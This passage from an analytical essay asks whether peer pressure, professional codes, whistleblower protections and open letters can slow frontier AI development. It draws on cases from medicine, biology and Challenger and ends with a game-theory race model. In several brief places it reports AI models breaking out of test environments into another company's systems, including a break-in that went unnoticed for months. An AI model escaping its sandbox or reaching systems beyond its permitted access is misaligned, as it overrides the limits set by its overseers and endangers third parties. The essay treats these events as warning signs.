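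These experiments support Granovetter's idea more than any particular number. None put a participant's job at risk, so they don't show how many employees would need to object, or how senior those employees would need to be.

### Telling people what their peers think

Montana's MOST of Us campaign against drunk driving tried to correct young adults' mistaken beliefs about their peers. From January 2002 to March 2003, it ran advertising telling people aged 21 to 34 that most Montanans their age did not drink and drive. The organizers concentrated the advertising in western counties, used eastern counties as a control, and left a buffer between the two. They surveyed random samples of young adults by telephone four times over 18 months.

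Wesley Perkins, Jeffrey Linkenbach and colleagues published the results in 2010. People in the campaign region became more accurate about their peers and more likely to use designated drivers. The share who said they had recently driven after drinking fell by about 2 percentage points in the campaign region and rose by about 12 in the control region.

The result is encouraging but not very secure. Most of the difference came from the rise in the control region, which has no good explanation, and local events can easily distort a comparison of two regions. People who have just heard that their peers don't drive drunk may also be less willing to admit that they do. Linkenbach directed the campaign he was helping to evaluate. A 2015 Cochrane review concluded that similar messages about student drinking had effects too small to matter much in practice.

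An experiment in Saudi Arabia involved something closer to a decision with moral weight and real social risk. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott asked about 500 married men in Riyadh whether women should be free to work outside the home. The great majority privately said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others had said so. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Among those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs. Correcting a false belief can therefore change important behavior, although most of the informed men still did not sign their wives up.

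Both campaigns could report reassuring facts because most young Montanans did avoid drunk driving and most of the Saudi men did support women's right to work. To do the same at a frontier company, somebody would have to ask staff whether they think a specific practice is wrong and how many of their colleagues think so. No such survey data seem to exist. If most staff turned out to approve of the practice, publishing that result would strengthen it.

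### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Soon afterwards, on July 28, employees of several competing AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

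The letter's single request is modest. The signers want Washington to back international work on the technology and the rules that the world would need in order to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, short of a full halt. Their argument, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprints in full, has three steps:

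- the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems;
- society may therefore need a way to buy time;
- competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The signers did not ask any company to stop, pause or slow down, or say that the time to do so had come. They named no capability that should trigger a slowdown and made no promises about their own work. Some news coverage misreported this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but would like the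 option of one. Such headlines could encourage people who want a slowdown by making their view look more common than the letter shows, but could also put off colleagues who would have supported the actual text.

The list of signatures grew quickly. On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy with 1,134 entries. Five days later the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The early copy includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

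Senior people signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI was cautious in its statement, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

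The signers were a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures at each company by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By that measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

LinkedIn is a rough guide to who works where, and many of those employees don't work on research. The figures also don't distinguish employees who never saw the letter from those who rejected it. The 9.8% figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is two-fifths of the way to Centola's 25% tipping point.

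The signers also hold very different opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Vie McCoy, another OpenAI employee, signed despite opposing a halt. All three could agree to the text because its only request is for preparation.

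In Granovetter's terms, mild wording and famous names lower the threshold for signing, but they also make each signature reveal less about the signer. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the tradeoff was not worth it. The letter opens by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared that line to engineers promoting a bridge they thought might well collapse. Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's alarm but answers that stronger wording would have lost the letter important signatures. He is probably right, though nobody tested another version.

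### Objecting by name

On September 7, six weeks after the letter, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a public post that he was leaving Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He believed that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as carefully.

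Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, though mostly from OpenAI. This time two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but cannot reliably align them.

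Coxon and Hubinger had both signed the July letter, according to akrolsmir's copy. Their September posts went much further because they described their own employer, not just the industry. The sequence fits a threshold model, since two colleagues, including Hubinger, spoke out publicly after Coxon did. But both were answering a post that had drawn a lot of attention, and Hubinger had already signed the letter, so they might have said much the same without Coxon.

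The people quoted in Nolan's article agreed with Coxon about the danger and about why companies continue despite it, but their quoted remarks do not include his conclusion that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Somebody can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that a careful company should build it, which is roughly how Anthropic's leaders have always explained themselves.

Pluralistic ignorance about the danger is unlikely at Anthropic. Its chief executive discusses catastrophe in public, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If staff are hiding an opinion from each other, it is more likely that the company should stop doing something it now does.

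There may be no hidden majority of AI researchers preoccupied with catastrophe. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyzes the concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers mentioned. Most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios and worried more about how people use AI day to day. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers. When a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers directly about extinction or something equally bad, the typical respondent gave it a 5% chance. These results are compatible because a person can take a 5% risk seriously and still name another concern first. Neither survey was limited to the staff of frontier companies, who could be more or less worried than other researchers.

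In November the reported doubts became more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

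OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic identified a weakness in the internal-use proposal, which would move the risk to the stage of development that outsiders find hardest to observe.

Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of whom worked outside the two companies. By Trask's count, the companies employ about 16,000 people between them. Two dozen well-placed people can reliably describe which arguments are going on, but not how many colleagues are on each side, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources' anonymity also reflects how unusual it still was to object openly, as Hubinger and Marks did, four months after their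 employers had endorsed the letter.

Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority seems to conflict with the complaint that executives are out of touch. Perhaps the two companies differ. Executives may also worry as much as they say and still decide to go ahead, which would look like indifference to their employees. Employees who judge their leaders by what the company does could then underestimate how much those leaders would welcome an objection.

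### What keeps the others quiet

Money is the most obvious reason for silence. Frontier companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn gradually and stop earning if they leave. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At that price an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $20 million. Speaking out may also threaten equity that employees have already earned, since *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked companies not to use that equity to punish critics. The financial pressure could weaken with time, because an employee who has sold enough shares to retire has much less to lose.

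AI staff could plausibly fear being blacklisted, because only a few companies train frontier models. A researcher known as a troublemaker at all of them may have to leave the field. But the companies also compete hard for a small number of experts, which should make it difficult for any of them to keep a good researcher out of work. Hubinger does not seem to have lost his job over his post, as Axios was still calling him Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. He is senior and well known, though, and a junior engineer could not safely assume the same treatment.

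Loyalty also discourages public criticism. People who joined a company because they believed in its mission may think that complaints belong inside it, particularly if rivals would exploit them. Some staff who seem silent from outside may be arguing vigorously within the company, and the debates that Mills describes suggest that this happens often.

Many also believe that leaving would make things worse, because someone less careful would take over. Qureshi summarizes a conversation with a writer who had interviewed researchers at frontier companies at length and off the record. The researchers acknowledged the risks and kept building. Hardly any could say what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old.

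An employee who sincerely believes that leaving makes things worse does not privately reject what the company is doing. This belief is not a fear, and publishing a poll of colleagues would not remove it. It is a reason to stay but not to keep quiet, and Hubinger and Marks both stayed and spoke out.

The belief still has some merit. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, and take their criticism with them. In Granovetter's crowd, if the person with a threshold of 0 goes home, none of the other 99 breaks a window. Departures could likewise make a company quieter without changing the opinions of those who remain. A public resignation like Coxon's does less damage to later dissent than a quiet one, because colleagues can still count the person who left among those who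 have objected.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. That number circulated in October, but it may not settle how common silence is. Asked why they kept quiet, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey also found that 72% would support a memorandum to pause work on AI capabilities.

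These figures deserve little weight. They come from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, and a percentage means little without a sound sample and method. "AI workers" is a far broader group than frontier company staff. The question also covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who let an inflated sales claim pass. Even a well-run survey with this question could not show how many people had kept quiet about a dangerous model. The reasons respondents gave are believable, but the evidence for them is how the companies pay and hire, and the survey adds little to it.

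### What an approved signature is worth

Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" risked little. Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Nolan notes that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, so its employees were asking the government for something their employer also wanted. Some of them may even have found it more awkward not to sign.

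Some employees evidently still saw a risk. Nearly a quarter of the signatures in the early copy (267 of 1,134) were anonymous. Some of those people may have signed before they knew their employers approved, and others may value their privacy. An anonymous signature adds to the total, which could reassure a hesitant colleague, but it can't show engineers that their own teammates agree.

Companies also give up little by supporting letters. On July 24, Microsoft and other firms had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reads it as an attempt to keep government from limiting such models in the name of safety. OpenAI signed that letter too. The two texts do not contradict each other, but measures to pace frontier development would be harder to enforce on models that anyone can copy.

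The companies' conduct changed less than the statements did. Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done in security tests. Yet on August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan. Nothing in the letter forbade this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk going first.

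The letter probably changed what people could say. Before July, an engineer who proposed slowing down might have expected colleagues to think the idea eccentric or disloyal. Afterwards, that engineer could point to the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Bicchieri's terms, employees now have more reason to expect that others will tolerate such talk, and some of the openness in September and November may be a result.

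For a norm against reckless development to exist, employees would also have to believe that most of their colleagues refuse to take part in some specific practice and would think less of anyone who did. The letter is not evidence of either, because it names no practice and its signers did not promise to refuse anything. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of conviction because he gave up his job, but he is one person, and the two colleagues who publicly backed him were still working at Anthropic when they did so.

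## What professions forbid their own members to do

Medicine is a profession, an occupation whose members hold each other to common rules and can lose the right to practice if they break them. Doctors expect their colleagues to refuse to falsify a patient's record, whereas an engineer who refuses to work on a training run is making a personal choice that colleagues may think disloyal.

### How a profession makes some acts unthinkable

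Medical students spend years among doctors who treat certain acts as out of the question, so most of them never seriously consider those acts. A written code lists the acts, and doctors who break it can lose their license to practice. Doctors also judge each other's work when they refer patients, sit on hospital committees and testify in malpractice suits. Some duties override an employer's wishes, such as American doctors' duty to report suspected child abuse.

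Together these give doctors both expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. They also weaken the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway, since a replacement would have the same training and could also lose their license.

The American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in executions. In February 2006 a federal judge ruled that California could use its usual drugs to execute Michael Morales only if an anesthesiologist made sure he was unconscious. Two anesthesiologists agreed to attend, but withdrew hours beforehand when they learned they might have to intervene. The state called off the execution and carried out no others in the next two decades, though lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed.

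The same code has been less effective in other states, several of which have had doctors attend executions, usually anonymously. In 2009 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that the state medical board could not discipline doctors for attending, because state law required a doctor to be there. The California doctors could stop an execution because the judge had made their presence a condition and no other doctor took their place.

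### What AI developers have

| | Doctors in the United States | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Medical school and supervised practice, including ethics | No compulsory course or degree |
| Written code | Professional codes and state rules | Codes of computing societies, for members only |
| License | Compulsory | None |
| Judgment by peers | Can end a career | Can damage a reputation or end a membership |
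| Duty above the employer | Several, with legal force | In the codes, without legal force |

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main societies for computing professionals, makes the public good "the central concern during all professional computing work" and treats violations as inconsistent with membership. Under the code, members must report signs of danger, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. Under another of its rules, if nobody can reliably predict a machine learning system's risks, its makers should keep reassessing them or not deploy it. Frontier companies could argue that they comply, because they keep testing their models after release. The code of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" (Xconomy, *New Ethics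 Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018).

Members who break these codes risk little. Under a 2022 version of ACM's enforcement rules, the penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to bans on attending conferences or publishing in its journals, and at most expulsion. A case that reached the full governing council needed the votes of three-quarters of its members. The society can decline any complaint, and it keeps proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. In the years after 2018, ACM received five to ten complaints a year under the code, and only two to five were in scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Don Gotterbarn of ACM told Xconomy that the society had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "it didn't happen a lot".

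Complainants normally have 180 days from the violation to file, although the chair can accept late complaints. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its model's January 2026 break-in, so a complaint about that test would ordinarily have been too late. Expulsion would also have little effect on a frontier researcher, because no company requires ACM membership and other organizations run the largest machine learning conferences. Confidential penalties also do little to show other developers what conduct their peers reject.

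### Recombinant DNA: a pause that led to rules

Biologists once stopped a line of research before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

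In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including some of the technique's inventors, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits.

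The people who condemned the experiments were thus those best able to do them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines, and universities that ignored them risked losing their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost several grants and his position as head of a division.

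NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, but milder rules remain, and American universities still have committees that review such work.

Conditions were unusually favorable for a pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly anyone was selling a product, and those who paused gave up some months of work. One funder could penalize most American violators. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, but most said they followed them.

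Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so no agency can enforce rules on them by withholding funding. AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 and adopted 23 principles, one of which asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed. Nobody's funding depended on following the principles, and the companies went on to race each other.

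### He Jiankui: condemnation after the fact

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus, so he exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit.

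Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once. More than 120 Chinese researchers called it crazy in a joint statement. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, was chairing a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong that week. He called the work irresponsible and said the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

He had a point, because several American scientists had known of the plan or the pregnancy. Some objected privately, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company. None warned the public, and no rule required them to.

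It was the state that punished He Jiankui. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China did not make implanting edited embryos a crime until 2021, so the court convicted him of practicing medicine without a license. Prosecutors could use medicine's licensing rules against him, but not the scientists' own norm.

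The prohibition on creating gene-edited babies held up better than the disgrace of He Jiankui, who had broken it. He left prison in 2022, opened a laboratory in Beijing and found donors to fund his work on a muscle-wasting disease. By 2025 he was proposing research on editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease and telling reporters he was proud of what he had done. American start-ups were also raising money to study embryo editing. Nobody else had publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited child by then, but the reaction in 2018 clearly had not persuaded everyone that it should never happen.

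### Challenger: how experts learned to accept a warning sign

The Morton Thiokol engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* spoke up in time and were right about the danger. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. On the evening of January 27, 1986, the engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch the next morning, when the forecast was unusually cold. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joint at 53°F, gas had blown past the first O-ring, and the engineers did not want to launch with the joint any colder.

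NASA's managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers approved the launch over the protests of two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

The Thiokol engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger had only their argument to support them. American states license engineers, but most exempt those who work for manufacturers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the launch approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead.

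The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and had not knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, as many people had concluded. She traced the trouble back to 1981, when engineers first saw heat damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for no such damage, but the engineers studied it, calculated that the seal would still hold, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When the damage happened again, they considered it within their experience, and when it was worse, they did new calculations and widened the limits.

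In what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, a group comes to accept something it would once have treated as a warning, because it has happened repeatedly without disaster. This can occur even when nobody is careless, since each decision can look reasonable compared with the one before.

By the night of the teleconference, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA usually demanded proof that it was safe. Boisjoly could not say how much the cold would increase the danger. NASA's engineers took pride in deciding by numbers, so a warning based on judgment seemed unprofessional to them. Their standard of rigor, which normally protected crews, made the warning easier to dismiss. In his own later account, McDonald blamed the managers more directly for giving in to a customer. Both explanations could be partly true, since pressure to launch works better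 on people who already think the risk is normal.

After the disaster, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. Thiokol sidelined McDonald until members of Congress intervened, and Boisjoly said that colleagues shunned him. The reforms did not prevent a similar disaster in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing at launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard the loss of foam as a maintenance problem.

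The same thing could happen at an AI company. Staff treat the first escape of a model from a test environment as an emergency, but they may treat the tenth as routine if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic and OpenAI did react to the incidents of 2026 by searching transcripts and taking steps to pause some training. The risk would be greater if a company raised its danger thresholds each time a model approached them.

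### From a right to warn to whistleblower law

Boisjoly was at least free to testify about what he knew. In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

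That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They asked companies to stop using such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk. They also wanted an anonymous channel for taking concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts, and no retaliation against staff who went public after that channel had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because they mostly cover people who report lawbreaking, and the practices these employees considered dangerous were legal.

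Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then disclosed that DeepMind's contract for researchers barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind now plans to amend the clause.

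California's SB 53 protects employees at frontier AI companies whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, if they report a violation of SB 53 or a danger that could become a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported only that a model might cause ten deaths would need to rely on other laws for protection.

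The leading federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" threat to national security, public health or public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government about the company's model before it broke into Hugging Face's systems.

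*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill of the same name, warned that the bill could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and this version includes contractors. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

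Even under a good law, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

These laws and bills allow employees to report a danger but don't require it. Doctors, by contrast, can face penalties for failing to report child abuse. A duty to report would give hesitant employees an answer to colleagues who call them disloyal, and it might have led the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans to report them. But it could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports from people protecting themselves, so lawmakers would have to define the reportable dangers narrowly.

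### The letters on military use

In early 2026 employees of rival AI companies tried to refuse collectively, much as members of a profession do. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would drive away military contractors.

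Staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", on February 26, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). They urged both companies to keep refusing the same two uses and argued that the government was using each company's fear of the others against it: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is close to Granovetter's reasoning about crowds, because people who would refuse alongside others may give in if they think they are alone. The Pentagon formally penalized Anthropic in March. The letter eventually had nearly a thousand signatures, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

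OpenAI's conduct changed somewhat. Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits, but the day after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Critics thought the deal could allow mass surveillance. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add language against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to widespread backlash. The letter was part of that backlash, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the boycott and the press coverage.

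On April 27, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. A third of those employees withheld their names for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google signed a deal for classified military work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

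Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon and that Google must loosen its safety filters on request. They considered the terms weaker than OpenAI's. Google did drop out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It gave notice on February 11, two weeks before the joint letter, so the letter cannot have been the reason.

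Protest had worked better at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened the staff and that Google had shut down internal mailing lists and a social network employees used to organize. By 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

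Anthropic kept to its refusal and says the resulting designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one version of the penalty as illegal retaliation against a critic (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second version, based on a different law. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

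A military has some reason not to want a supplier deciding how it may fight. But in this dispute the state penalized the supplier's refusal, which reverses the usual position of a profession. A doctor who refuses to do something unethical can often count on the state's licensing rules for support.

Staff at DeepMind's London office hope to win a contractual right to decline projects on ethical grounds. On November 12, two unions asked a British government body to order a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that management's legal position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which projects people work on. If the company is right, a recognized union could still organize a collective protest but could not demand a conscience clause.

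### Licenses and oaths

Several people have proposed making AI development more like medicine. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted a Hippocratic oath for AI practitioners in 2018. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma went further and called for licensed AI engineers, with educational requirements, a binding code and liability for malpractice. Altman instead suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that an agency license the companies that build the most capable models, which would leave their employees' duties unchanged.

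An oath alone adds little to existing codes, but a government can penalize people who break it. Since 2015, Dutch bank employees have had to swear to act with integrity and put customers' interests first. A disciplinary body can fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from banking for up to three years. Many of its cases have involved forged signatures or employees looking at accounts without permission. These offenses are easier to prove than a reckless decision by a board, and enforcing an oath for AI developers might likewise catch small offenses more often than dangerous ones.

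A license also needs a standard of care, an agreed level of competence and caution below which work counts as negligent. ACM rejected licensing for software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field's knowledge was too immature for a license to guarantee anything. AI safety is even less settled, as the disputes over danger thresholds and perplexity show. Courts often judge doctors by what competent colleagues customarily do. If every frontier company trained models before it understood how to control them, a developer who did the same would meet a standard based on custom. *Challenger*'s engineers and managers also complied with standards that had slipped.

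People enter AI from mathematics, physics and many other fields, and some have no degree, so a compulsory qualification could shut out good researchers. A voluntary one might attract hardly anyone. American licensing boards introduced a professional exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

The Dutch rules suggest a way around this, because they apply to anyone who works at a bank, whatever they studied. A government could likewise cover everyone at a frontier company, or it could license only the people in a few jobs. The US government does the latter at nuclear plants, where it individually licenses the operators at a reactor's controls, who can shut the reactor down.

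Employers' control of computing power is a harder problem. A doctor who quits can treat patients elsewhere, but almost nobody can train a frontier model without the company's data centers. The company can also usually reassign a reluctant engineer's task. Liguori thinks researchers have more leverage than they realize, because their skills are scarce and a strike would be costly. A law could strengthen their position by requiring a licensed person's signature before a large training run begins. When McDonald refused to sign, Thiokol found another manager who would, but it might have failed if every possible signer had risked losing a license.

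Such a rule would work only while companies need people to do or approve the research. A professional code would not bind an AI agent that ran an experiment in an engineer's place. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to refuse, and those who remain will have to judge more work they did not do themselves.

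## Whether disapproval can hold against competition

A driver gives up little by staying sober, but a frontier AI company that slows down alone may lose customers, researchers and its lead to a less careful rival. If so, a campaign that shames only the most conscientious company could make things worse.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace their work or race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend more, check less and share the danger. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both will race.

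Now suppose that racing also costs a company s in stigma, for instance because recruits turn it down.

| | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A company that paces gets | 3 | 0 |
| A company that races gets | 4 − s | 1 − s |

Against a pacing rival, pacing is better if 3 > 4 − s. Against a racing rival, it is better if 0 > 1 − s. Both conditions come to s > 1, so a company that feels a stigma above 1 will pace even if its rival does not. The outcome then depends on who feels it:

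| Who feels a stigma of 2 | What the companies do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both race | 1 and 1 |
| Both | Both pace | 3 and 3 |
| Only the first | The first paces, the second races | 0 and 4 |

In the last case, the campaigners have persuaded the company that responds to disapproval, but the other company still advances the frontier as fast as it can. The lead has also passed to the company that cares less about its reputation, and that company is unlikely to be the safer of the two. Stigma that affects companies unevenly can therefore change which one leads without reducing the danger.

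The threshold of 1 depends on the numbers in the example. If a lone racer could win 40 instead of 4, stigma would have to exceed 37 to stop a company from breaking away while its rival paced. The real prize is very large. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

Stigma may also disappear when everyone races, as the moral cost does in the drunk-driving model. In that case s applies only in the first column. Two pacing companies will then keep pacing, but two racing companies will keep racing because neither has a reason to slow down first. Each would need good evidence that its rival had slowed down too, which is hard to get when the work happens inside the rival's data centers.

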